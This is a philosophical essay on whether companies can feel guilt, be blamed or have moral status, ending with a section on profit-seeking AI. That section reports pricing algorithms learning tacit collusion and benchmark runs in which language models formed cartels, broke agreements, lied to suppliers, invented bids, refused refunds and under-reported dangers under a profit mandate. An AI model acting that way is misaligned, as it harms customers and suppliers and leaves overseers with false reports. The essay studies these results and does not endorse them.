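In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), Strawson pointed out that someone who treads on your hand may hurt you just as much by accident as out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. He used the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude, guilt and other responses to the good or ill will people show each other. Many philosophers now think of blame as a way of addressing the wrongdoer. *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (Björnsson and Hess 2017) describes indignation as a demand that someone respect certain values, and guilt as what seems to meet that demand. On this view, blaming something that can't feel guilt means demanding a response it can't give.

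LeBar (2019) discusses the demanding view that members of the moral community must be able both to respond to moral reasons and to deal with other moral agents one to one, with the full range of reactive attitudes. LeBar opens with an example from July 2015, when executives of a Mitsubishi mining company apologised to American former prisoners of war who had done forced labour for it during the Second World War. The executives had played no part in the forced labour, so if the apology expressed guilt about one's own conduct, the guilt had to be the company's.

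Amy Sepinwall, who teaches legal studies at the Wharton School, thinks that no company can feel guilty. In INSEAD Knowledge's *The Unemotional Corporation*, she gives two reasons why this matters. First, to tell right from wrong, you have to imagine how an act would feel to the person it affects, which requires having had feelings yourself. Second, blame is partly meant to hurt the person blamed, by producing "the sinking feeling in her stomach, the internal cringe".

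Her first reason is weaker, because a company could rely on employees to do the imagining. Her second reason doesn't depend on what the company understands. In later work, Sepinwall argues that even if a company is a moral agent, it isn't blameworthy, because only a being with feelings can experience guilt.

Sepinwall still wants courts to be able to punish companies. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she says that a court may not punish a human adult to deter others unless that person is guilty. She argues that because a company isn't a moral person, it is enough that punishing it is likely to deter. She also suggests treating a company as its senior managers' project, which a court could damage to punish them, for example by barring the company from public contracts.

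A firm that nobody can blame might therefore face harsher treatment than a person. A life sentence for shoplifting would be unjust, however well it deterred other thieves. But if desert sets no limit on what a court may do to the valve firm, the court could fine it far more than the harm it did. The main limit would be the suffering of innocent shareholders and employees, which Sepinwall takes seriously.

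People blame some wrongdoers who will never feel guilty, such as dictators who died without regrets. Sepinwall can reply that the dictators were capable of guilt. But blame also has purposes that don't depend on the target's feelings. Hormio observes that workers who publicly blame their employer are also drawing outsiders' attention to how it treats them. The neighbours would have that reason to blame the valve firm even if Sepinwall is right about guilt.

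Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, describes a paradox in which companies can produce blameworthy actions but lack the capacities that would make them fit targets of angry blame. His solution, which resembles his view of psychopaths, is that there is more than one kind of responsibility, and a company can have some kinds without being a fit target of anger.

### Guilt without the feeling

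Björnsson and Hess think that companies can have everything about guilt that matters for moral agency. They extend the functional account of agency to moral emotions. A guilty person typically:

- believes that she is to blame for something bad, and keeps her attention on it
- accepts treatment that would otherwise be disrespectful, and bears the cost of compensating her victims
- tries to change her ways
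- does at least some of this because she is responsible, and not because it will help her

Their example is an imaginary chemicals maker called Acme (not Piovarchy's ACME), which wants to make a profit but also to be environmentally responsible. A rival, B-Corp, accuses it of polluting a river. Acme investigates, and its board votes to accept that the company is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to protect the river and starts preparing to clean it up. Employees become more careful without anyone telling them to, and their colleagues encourage this, so the change lasts.

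All this could happen even if every employee privately thought Acme was innocent. Björnsson and Hess therefore say that the guilt, or its moral equivalent, belongs to the company. If the consultant later finds that B-Corp polluted the river and lied about it, Acme can withdraw its apology, publish the evidence and consider retaliating. This response would be the equivalent of indignation.

The profit-only firm can do everything on the list except the last item. Suppose the valve has burst, and an apology and clean-up beyond what the law requires would cost 8 million. The valve firm does both if they would win back 10 million of business, but neither if they would win back only 7 million. Even if the firm cleaned the river well, its apology would be what Björnsson and Hess call crocodile tears.

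On this view, the policy of apologising need not have been adopted for noble reasons. Acme can have adopted it partly to protect its image, as long as it now apologises because it is responsible for harm. The case is similar to that of the founder who made her firm honest because honesty was profitable.

Even so, victims often want a wrongdoer to suffer a little, and Acme doesn't seem to suffer at all. Björnsson and Hess reply that the pain of guilt isn't strictly necessary for moral agency, and that a company can have a substitute for it. When Acme tries to change its values, the new ones conflict with its old habits and commitments, and the company has a reason to avoid that kind of disruption. The second claim is hard to accept, because the difficulty of reorganising a company isn't remorse.

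The first answer is better, because critics must then explain what the feeling adds once a company attends to the harm, makes amends and reforms for the right reasons. Sepinwall would say that making the wrongdoer feel bad is part of the point of blame. Björnsson and Hess also accept that their argument is conditional. If companies can have beliefs and goals on the functional account, they can also have the equivalent of guilt, but someone who finds corporate guilt absurd may reject the functional account for that reason.

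### Feeling through the members

Stephanie Collins looks for real feelings inside the company. In *I, Volkswagen* (2022), she points out that a complicated robot might meet the functional account of agency, yet people don't think today's robots are blameworthy. She thinks robots lack moral self-awareness, which involves awareness of having done wrong. In her view, a company can have this awareness because it is partly made up of its members. When an engineer at the valve firm reads about sick children and thinks, as a member of the firm, "we did this", her awareness can also be the firm's.

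Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, similarly argues that companies have emotional states drawn from their members' emotions, though a narrower range than people have. On this view, a company might occasionally be able to plead duress, an excuse that depends on acting from fear.

Olof Leffler objects to Collins in *Zombies Incorporated*. He argues that if a company felt shame or fear through its members, those feelings would be much like ordinary human ones and should matter as much. Punishing a company too harshly would then be as troubling as punishing a person too harshly, which he thinks is plainly false. Collins could reply that the feelings do matter, and that people already count them when they count the members' feelings.

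A more serious difficulty is explaining why the engineer's guilt is also the firm's. Presumably it has to be able to affect what the firm does, as your own guilt can affect what you do. In the valve firm, her guilt can do that only by costing the firm money. So even if companies can feel guilt through their members, a strict profit-only rule largely prevents this firm from doing so.

### Moral actors

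Hormio avoids the dispute about corporate feelings by separating responsibility from moral agency. She accepts that moral agents must be able to feel the pull of moral reasons, and she doesn't claim that companies can. Instead she calls companies "moral actors", agents that can hold and express moral positions of their own. A moral position is a view about the value of others, and an agent can express it through its actions as well as its words.

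Atlantis, her imaginary online retailer, has never said that its warehouse workers' health doesn't matter, but its conduct expresses that position. When angry employees gather in the car park, they are challenging that position.

The company's position may be one that no manager holds. Hormio imagines a board whose members each vote for two areas of investment, and safety doesn't get enough votes because everyone is thinking about customers and fast deliveries. The company's position can also differ from its official policy. Suppose Atlantis adopts an equal-opportunities plan for its 200 warehouses, but senior managers never check whether anyone follows it. People can then fairly accuse Atlantis of paying lip service to equality.

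Hormio distinguishes expressing a position from merely displaying one. A stone left at your door with an insult painted on it displays the insult, but arguing with the stone would be pointless. You can argue with a company because its members can recognise a new moral concern and change what the company does. She therefore thinks that a group could not be a moral actor if none of its members were moral agents.

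This is also why she finds Björnsson and Hess's account too mechanical. Existing procedures may be enough when a company has to clean up a river it polluted. They are less useful when the wrong is unfamiliar, as online bullying was when it first appeared, because someone has to understand why it is wrong before anyone can write a procedure for it. She compares an apology that follows automatically from a finding of harm to a robot dealing with bullying at work. She doesn't think a company has really apologised if no member feels guilt on its behalf.

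On her account, the neighbours can blame the valve firm without supposing that it feels anything, as long as the directors can change the rule. Hormio says that blaming a company would make no sense if it would carry on mechanically whatever anyone said, so a firm with a rule that nobody could change would be closer to the painted stone.

Sepinwall could still object that the neighbours' anger produces guilt only in the members, so the members are its real targets. Hormio would probably reply that the members need to feel guilty about something they did together, in their roles, though perhaps none of them did it, or even wanted it, as individuals.

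### From blame to rights

People who want to blame companies often don't want to give them rights. Sepinwall (2015), in *Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs*, describes these as two conflicting anxieties: if companies aren't moral agents, nobody can blame them, but if they are, people may have to recognise their moral rights. In the 1980s, Thomas Donaldson, Rita Manning and Nani Ranken used the second anxiety against French's claim that corporations are moral persons. Kendy Hess later summarised their argument:

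1. If corporations are moral agents, they are also persons.
2. If they are persons, they are entitled to important rights of the kind that people have traditionally reserved for human beings.
3. That is absurd.
4. So corporations are not moral agents.

This is a reductio, an argument that a claim is false because it leads to an absurd result. Donaldson himself rejected the first step. He thought corporations are moral agents, and so have responsibilities, but aren't moral persons and lack many of a person's rights.

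Sepinwall doesn't think Donaldson can separate moral agency from rights so easily. On one theory, rights protect choices, so anything that can make considered choices can have rights, including every moral agent. On the other main theory, rights protect interests, and companies seem to have interests, such as staying solvent. Donaldson could reply that the only interests that count are those that matter for a being's own sake, and that only conscious beings have them. But Sepinwall thinks moral agency requires consciousness too, so Donaldson would then have to give up the claim that corporations are moral agents.

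The last step is open to question. Garthoff holds that an agent needs consciousness to have moral standing but not to have obligations, and anyone who agrees with Björnsson and Hess about guilt can say the same. The old reductio then fails at its first step, though it still works against anyone who thinks moral agency is enough for a full set of rights.

Hasnas directs a version of this argument at Pettit. According to a familiar democratic principle, anyone whose interests are affected by a government's decisions should have a say in that government. Taxes and safety laws affect companies. If companies are also agents that can understand and judge the issues, as Pettit's conditions for responsibility imply, it seems they should have votes. Hasnas leaves open whether this counts against Pettit's theory or in favour of corporate voting.

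Whatever companies are, there is a practical reason not to let them vote. As the legal scholar Richard Epstein has noted, people can set up new companies whenever they like, so a rich person could acquire a thousand votes in an afternoon. Sepinwall likewise thinks companies shouldn't vote even if they turn out to be persons. She adds that an organisation can have some rights without being a person. When Alabama demanded the membership lists of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People during the civil rights protests, the association successfully claimed a right to privacy, which protected its members from the state.

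### Could anyone wrong a company?

In 2019 the philosopher Kenneth Silver accepted a conclusion that others considered absurd, that corporations may be moral patients. He argued that people who believe in corporate agency should grant that companies have several properties that might make something a moral patient, or at least that nobody can rule them out. These include having ends of its own, being able to reason, caring about things, and feeling pleasure and pain. Feeling is the hardest case, but Silver thinks people may be bad at recognising consciousness in something so unlike themselves, and that the moral stakes are too high to assume it isn't there.

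He doesn't conclude that companies should have the same rights as people. People value their lives and their freedom, whereas a company might value the security of its assets and its ability to pay its shareholders. Treating a company properly could therefore be quite different from treating a person properly.

Eric Schwitzgebel gives a more direct argument for group consciousness in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). By materialism he means, roughly, the view that people are made entirely of physical matter and are conscious because of how it is organised. He asks readers to imagine intelligent aliens with millions of ant-like insects in their heads instead of brain cells. If the aliens talked, made plans and protected themselves, a materialist would have no good reason to deny that they were conscious. The United States also takes in information, represents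 itself and responds to threats, and it consists of smaller creatures that exchange signals. Schwitzgebel thinks it is hard for a materialist to accept one case and reject the other.

Leffler replies that companies are extremely unlikely to be conscious, so a theory that implies they are probably contains a mistake. He answers Silver in a similar way, saying that the great difference between rocks and people is a reason to doubt that rocks have feelings, not a reason to suspect bias. He adds that there are moral risks on both sides, because companies with strong rights could do a lot of harm to people and animals.

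Schwitzgebel's argument for group consciousness is much weaker for a firm than for a country, though this doesn't identify the mistake in it. A country's three hundred million people exchange an enormous amount of information, whereas a holding company may consist of three directors who meet twice a year. Christian List and Bryce Huebner both think a group could be conscious in principle, but they deny that any existing group is. Huebner suggests that experience may require faster and denser connections than people can have with each other.

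Leffler also rebuilds the old reductio without the word "person". He defines a standard agent as one with the same type of psychology as a human being. Standard agents deserve an important kind of moral concern, companies don't, and so companies aren't standard agents. He supports the second step with cases:

- **Politics:** it would be wrong to stop adults from voting or joining parties, but most people are happy to stop companies from doing so.
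- **Welfare:** a president has to settle a dispute in which workers want a 5% pay rise and companies want to invest the money instead. Either decision would satisfy desires to the same degree, and nothing else depends on it. Leffler thinks it is obvious that the workers should win.
- **Punishment:** it would be monstrous to kill or maim a man for driving a gas-guzzling car and spreading misinformation about the climate. It may be fine to close or break up a coal company that does the same amount of damage.

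He thinks these judgements are more certain than any theory of corporate minds, much as G. E. Moore was more certain that he had hands than of any argument that he didn't.

Silver could say that the third case compares unlike things, because closing a company is nothing like killing a man if the company doesn't mind. Some companies arrange their own break-up because the parts are worth more separately. Leffler answers that companies are treated worse, not just differently, because people can ignore a company's interests even when those interests are supposed to be equal to a human being's. The pay dispute supports him best, since that case stipulates that both sides' desires are equal.

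Leffler compares companies to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. He thinks companies may still have some status as "notable" things. People should take note of a notable thing, but their own interests determine how, whereas the status of a "respectable" thing limits what people may do to it for their own benefit. They might preserve a famous company (he suggests IKEA) as they would a pyramid, or let it go bankrupt and remember it in a museum. It is hard to see how this differs from having no moral status, and Leffler accepts that anyone who rejects the distinction should probably say that companies have none.

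People still feel that they owe companies something, such as payment of a bill. Lovett and Riedener trace this feeling to people's interest in acting together. They think group agency is especially excellent because groups can do more complex things than individuals can. Leffler doubts that complexity is valuable in itself, since "less is often more". He thinks people have practical reasons to treat companies as if they deserved respect, partly because this builds trust. He thinks they also have practical reasons to stop doing so when something serious is at stake.

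### What a profit-only firm could lose

On one well-known theory of well-being, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want, whether or not you feel satisfied. If the valve firm literally wants profit, on this theory losing money is bad for the firm itself, and nothing else could make up for the loss because profit is all it wants.

We can test whether the firm itself is a victim by imagining a case where none of its people lose anything. Suppose the government closes the plant, pays the shareholders more than their shares were worth, finds the staff better jobs and settles all the debts. The firm will never make the profits it would have made, so it has failed at its only aim, yet nobody seems to have a complaint. By contrast, if someone kills your cat and compensates you generously, you may have no further complaint, but the cat has still lost its life.

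Counting the firm as an extra victim also gives strange results. Suppose the valve were less dangerous, so that a spill would do 120 million of harm instead of 200 million, but the chance of a spill was still 10% and the courts would still make the firm pay 60 million. On average, the repair would cost the shareholders 4 million and save the neighbours 6 million, so it seems worth doing. But adding the firm's own loss of 4 million to the shareholders' loss brings the total to 8 million, more than the neighbours would save, and the repair seems wrong.

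The owners could raise the figure to 16 million by registering two holding companies, one to own the valve firm and another to own the first holding company. Each would also end up 4 million short of its aim. But registering two more companies can't make the neighbours' safety matter less.

So if a firm feels nothing, frustrating its pursuit of profit probably harms only people. This would be true even if the firm had other aims. If the valve firm also aimed to make the best seals in the country, closing it would frustrate both aims, but only people would be worse off for losing the seals.

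An organisation's aim affects what its members can lose. Hormio mentions a conductor who, at her retirement, speaks of her love for her orchestra. If someone closed the orchestra, money couldn't fully compensate the players, because they care about playing together. People whose only interest in a firm is the money they get from it are much easier to compensate. If Lovett and Riedener are right that duties towards organisations depend on members' interests, people will usually owe less to a profit-only firm than to an orchestra.

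### How people judge companies and robots

Leffler gives his judgements extra weight because so many people share them, so it matters what people think. In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural sentences about a company sounded. People were comfortable saying that a company believed, wanted or intended something, but not that it was experiencing great joy. They also found it more natural to say that a company was upset about a court ruling than that it was "feeling upset". That difference may come partly from the wording, since "feeling upset about the ruling" sounds less odd than "feeling upset" on its own.

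Later results are less clear. Björnsson and Hess cite a 2010 study in which people were somewhat willing to attribute experiences to companies, with large differences between cultures. They also cite a 2013 study suggesting that people who do this are usually thinking of particular employees. In *Corporate Insecthood* (2022), Nina Strohminger and Matthew Jordan concluded that people view companies more as they view insects than as they view human beings.

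Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested how people assign blame. They recruited 614 people in the United States online and kept the 513 who passed their checks. Each participant read one of 12 versions of a story in which Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company, uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontractor called Jarvis Ltd, or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not. Either a dry season made many local people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Participants then rated Jarvis on scales from 1 to 7.

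| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How wrong was the action? | Much more wrong if Jarvis knew; no clear overall difference between human, company and robot |
| How much blame does Jarvis deserve? | Much more if Jarvis knew; about the same for human and company, somewhat less for the robot |
| Did Jarvis know, or want, to pollute the water? | No clear overall difference between human, company and robot |

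Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors didn't explain, and the type of agent for only about 4%. Participants could also say that the company or the robot merely "had information" about the pollution, but they didn't prefer this to saying that it knew.

Surprisingly, when the robot knew about the pollution, participants blamed it less if the pollution made people ill than if rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that when people get hurt, participants look for a human who is really responsible. They may not need to look as hard when a company is to blame, because a company already has people in it.

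That possibility also makes the result for companies harder to interpret. Someone who reads that "Jarvis Ltd" knew about the pollution may imagine a man called Jarvis who runs a small business. The experiment used only one story, didn't ask whether the company could feel guilty, and didn't include a company that was unable to consider anything except profit. The experiment is fairly good evidence that Americans will blame a company as readily as a person for knowingly causing pollution, but it isn't good evidence that they blame the company as something separate from its people.

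If people blame companies they believe can't feel anything, then ordinary blame may depend less on the target's capacity for guilt than Sepinwall thinks. She could answer that these people are mistaken, and no survey could prove her wrong. A better test would be to describe two companies that cause the same spill, one with remorseful staff and one whose staff don't care, and ask people how much blame each company deserves, apart from any blame its employees deserve.

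Surveys are even less useful for finding out whether companies really have feelings. Until the 1980s, many doctors believed that newborn babies hardly felt pain, and surgeons sometimes operated on them with little or no anaesthetic. Doctors changed their minds because of evidence about the babies, such as their stress hormones during surgery. Nobody has yet worked out what would count as equivalent evidence for a company.

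## Software that is told to maximise profit

A firm that cares only about profit is hard to find, because every real firm employs people who may care about more than money. Some software comes closer. A pricing program can be trained to maximise profit alone, and it has no employees who know why poisoning a river is wrong. A language model that runs a shop is different because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, and its developer has trained it to behave in certain ways, long before anyone asks it to make money.

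### Two programs that learned to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. In the basic version, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each round, each program chooses one of 15 prices and is then given its own profit and the other's price. If each seller chose the most profitable response to the other's current price, both would eventually charge about 1.47. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.92.

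The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table that scores every price in every situation. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 scores. A score, Q, estimates how much profit will follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profit counted at a discount. After each round the program corrects the score it has just used:

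new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the new situation)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the program learns, and δ is the weight it gives to future profit. Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.95, the old score is 5, this round's profit is 0.3 and the best score in the new situation is 5.2. The new score is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (0.3 + 4.94), or about 5.02, so the program now rates that price slightly higher. The programs often picked prices at random at first, and less often as the rounds went by.

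Nobody programmed them to collude, and they had no way to send each other messages, but after hundreds of thousands of rounds they usually settled on prices well above 1.47. Their profits rose 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its own price in response, which made the first cut unprofitable. Both prices then climbed back over the next few rounds. When the programs gave no weight to future profit, so that the threat of a price war could not deter them, prices fell much closer to the competitive level.

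Economists disagree about how far this result carries over to real markets. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that such prices can arise because the programs stop experimenting too early, rather than because they have learned a clever strategy. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found in 2022 that prices end up much closer to the competitive level if, after every round, the programs also work out what the prices they didn't choose would have earned.

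The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. In a 2024 paper, Stephanie Assad and colleagues used sudden changes in how stations set prices to identify those that had probably adopted pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. This fits the laboratory result, but the researchers could not observe directly which stations used the software or how it worked.

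A program of this kind is a purer profit-seeker than the valve firm, because it chooses by estimated profit alone and nobody can raise an objection at a meeting. But that doesn't make it a better candidate for having values. In one way it is less flexible than the robot that keeps cylinders upright. If customers' tastes changed overnight, it would keep using its old scores until enough rounds had corrected them. Piovarchy thinks ACME is blameworthy because it knows about the harm it does and goes ahead. The pricing program has no information about customers beyond prices and profits. Nothing in its table represents them, so it can't judge that they don't matter.

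Those customers still pay more, although nobody decided that they should. If two shopkeepers install such programs in good faith, they haven't made the agreement that cartel law usually requires. There may then be a responsibility gap. It doesn't last long, though, because a shopkeeper who finds out what the program is doing and leaves it on has decided to keep charging the higher prices.

### A floor of $2.15

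The company Andon Labs tests how AI systems behave when they work for long periods without supervision. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and the model's score is the money in its bank account at the end. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

In July 2026 the company published an Arena test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian report, describes the set-up. Each model had to make more money than its rivals on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. The models could email each other under human names, and knew that the others were models but not which was which. They also had an address for their "management", which replied to every message that it might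 or might not act on the report, and never did.

All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised they would all sell out within days. The other two agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes.

Suppose, for simplicity, that customers buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine. At $2.15, each machine sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. On the day Sol drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60. If the others match it the next day and the price stays there, each machine makes $19.20 a day, 30 cents less than under the agreement. Sol's losses would take 127 days to use up the extra $38.10 it made on the first day. The pricing programs had learned to punish a price cut severely enough to make it unprofitable, whereas Sol's rivals relied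 only on its promise to keep to the agreement.

Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Sizov reports that Opus emailed Sol to accuse it of manipulation, but added that it would not report Sol to head office because Sol's conduct was competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus then matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained to management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified.

TechFeed, a Japanese digest, reports that Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus dropped an agreement with Kimi and didn't tell it for a week, while Kimi faced low prices from both competitors. Opus also started wholesaling without being asked, and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should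 have led to refunds. Opus also recognised that fixing prices could be illegal.

Andon Labs reports in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) that none of these three newer models colluded, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5 had joined or proposed price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it told a new supplier that its old one had charged about a fifth less than it really had.

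The solo results, in which each model starts with $500, are useful for asking whether misconduct pays:

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Cartels in all its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
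| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; rejected every cartel |

The model that made the most money was the one that never lied. Opus 5.5's refusal to collude can't explain why it earned less than Opus 5 in these runs, because a model playing alone has no rivals to collude with. In an earlier comparison, reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels than its predecessors, showed none of their deception, and made less money. That looks more like a trade-off between good conduct and profit, but Opus 4.8 may just have been worse at running the business.

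### A final end, a role or a game?

The models' conduct in July looks like that of a profit-only firm run by someone clever and unscrupulous. Profit could have been their final end, at least during the test. They could also have been following instructions, as an employee does, or treating the test as a game.

Profit is unlikely to be an agent's final end if the agent gives it up as soon as someone changes the subject. The same model can undercut a rival in one conversation and help a child with homework in the next, without trying to charge. Similarly, a barrister may work single-mindedly for a client's acquittal but not care about it after the trial.

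A model that is instructed to seek profit also won't necessarily do so. In 2025 Anthropic had a version of its model Claude run a real shop in its office. Its instructions included "Your task is to generate profits" (Willison, *Project Vend*, 2025). But employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). An agent that sought only profit might make a bad deal by mistake, but it wouldn't lower a price because the customer was persuasive. Claude's readiness to please seems to have been stronger than its instructions.

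Other experiments also suggest that the same instruction affects models very differently. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profitability in a scenario that involved covering up serious crimes. Twelve went along with the cover-up in at least half the runs, seven of them systematically. The other four resisted. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six models ran two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days, each trying to maximise its own net income. The researchers then gave both roasters a revenue target and looked at how the rival roaster responded to improper proposals. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused all of them, while other models often accepted.

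If the instruction to maximise profit fully determined what models did, their behaviour would differ only because of differences in skill. A profit-only agent could refuse to join a cartel because it expected the others to cheat, so a refusal doesn't prove that a model has scruples. But that explanation is much less plausible for a model that refuses every time, whoever asks. Its refusals seem more likely to come from training that the instruction didn't override.

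The instruction can also change what a model reports. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) describes 3,600 trials in which eight models from different companies assessed ambiguous signs of danger, some under a mandate to maximise profit. The mandate warned against both raising needless alarms and failing to report real risks, but it still shifted the models' judgements by 6.8 percentage points towards letting things pass and made them 13.9 points less likely to take the matter to the board. They also rated the same danger as less severe. An equally forceful safety mandate produced no comparable shift.

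A model whose estimates become more optimistic when someone mentions profit fails in a way the valve firm doesn't. The firm needs an accurate estimate of the chance of a spill, and goes wrong only in deciding what to do about it. The model would give its owners bad information even by their own standards. It is less clear why the safety mandate produced no shift, but the models may already have been so cautious that the mandate added little.

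Training may have produced some of the misconduct as well as some of the restraint. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that models misbehave if their training rewarded misbehaviour, but don't want to think of themselves as bad, and so rationalise it. "Want" may be too strong a word. Still, an agent that makes excuses, unlike a pricing program, has at least learned that such conduct needs justifying, though it may have learned this only as a fact about how people write.

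The third possibility is that the models treated the test as a game. Bluffing in poker isn't lying, and a model that believes its customers and suppliers are imaginary may not be showing how it would treat real ones. Shortly before the July test, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies, as TechFeed summarises him, that people can tell a video game from real life but nobody has shown that a model can. His reply is a good reason to worry about the July results, but it doesn't make them good evidence of what the models would do with real money.

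In research at Harvard Business School, models also ran a simulated vending business for a year. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes a "broad pattern" of misconduct, including lying and collusion. The headline's comparison of the models to firms is fair as far as conduct goes, but a manager who cheats a supplier knows that the supplier exists, and it is again unclear whether the models believed theirs did.

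Andon Labs has since given models real businesses to run. The early listings on its *Make Me a Million-Bench* include a seller of Santa-themed products that made four sales and lost $177, and a printer of funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503. At that level of skill, it would be hard to tell from a model's accounts whether it was seeking profit at all. Its reasoning and emails would be better evidence, particularly if it turned down a profitable deal because the customer was about to make a mistake.

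Of the three explanations, the assigned role fits the evidence best, though models don't all play the role in the same way. If that explanation is right, a language model told to maximise profit is a less clear case of a profit-only agent than the valve firm. It is more like a new manager at the firm, who arrives with her own habits and may or may not let the firm's rule override them.

Whether those habits are values depends on the tests that philosophers apply to people and firms. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes, as a standing policy, that it would hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. Bratman ties valuing to such policies, so this comes close to valuing on his account, although the notes last only as long as the run. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals come closer to meeting Frankfurt's test, if the model was really asking whether it should act on the most profitable plan. Both models would probably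 fail Scheffler's test, because nobody has shown that a model is emotionally vulnerable to anything.

### Could the program have done otherwise?

People often assume that an agent needs free will before anyone can blame it. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that an AI system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
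- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different things it could do.
- **Causal control:** those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

A competent adult who signs a contract meets all three conditions, while a sleepwalker doesn't. The conditions don't require anyone to break the laws of nature or to have chosen their own character. If they did, humans would fail too. List borrows Daniel Dennett's observation that people consist of trillions of mindless cells, so having mindless parts can't rule out free will in a machine.

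List tests whether something meets the conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that chooses. He has argued similarly that people can't make sense of what companies, courts and states do without treating them as agents with goals, and both he and Hess have defended the idea that such groups can have free will. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes List's position as being that agency can exist in biological, social or electronic "hardware". Anyone who accepts the argument for firms therefore needs a reason other than the difference in hardware to reject it for software.

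Opus 5.5 seems to meet the conditions fairly well. The natural explanation of its behaviour in the Arena is that it considered joining a cartel, could have done so and declined. The pricing program is a borderline case. Its table of 3,375 scores is enough to explain its next price completely, but "it cut its price because its rival did, and will raise it again" is a much more convenient explanation and helps people predict its next few moves. If convenience is enough, even this program has a little free will, which many people would take as a reason to require more. List thinks Dennett's original test makes agency depend too much on the observer, and he wants to reinterpret it.

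List's discussion of Martin Luther is relevant to the valve firm. Luther supposedly told his accusers, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett took this as a free choice by a man who could not have chosen differently. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. Directors who say they can't repair the valve because it doesn't pay may likewise be able to repair it, but reject that option because of what they are committed to.

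None of this makes an AI system a moral agent. Free will in List's sense is only the ability to choose, and moral agency also requires moral judgement. The pricing program cannot make moral judgements. A language model, unlike the valve firm's formula, can discuss right and wrong at length, but its moral competence also depends on whether its judgements control its actions. If Opus 5 fixed prices knowing that this might be illegal, its moral judgements do not seem to have had much control over its pricing.

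### A company with no people in charge

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) asks how the law could deal with AI systems that do harm, leaving aside whether they are moral agents. It describes a hypothetical man who taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up his home internet. The app makes 17 copies of itself, which consult systems from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the systems involved no longer exist, and the rest report that they stayed within their instructions. Nobody can tell which of them did it, or even how many there were.

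Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law needs to establish for AI. "Thin" identity connects each AI's actions to a responsible human. "Thick" identity picks out lasting AI agents with coherent goals of their own, so that a penalty lands on the agent that caused the harm. They think thick identity will matter because people will often be unable to supervise what their AI systems do.

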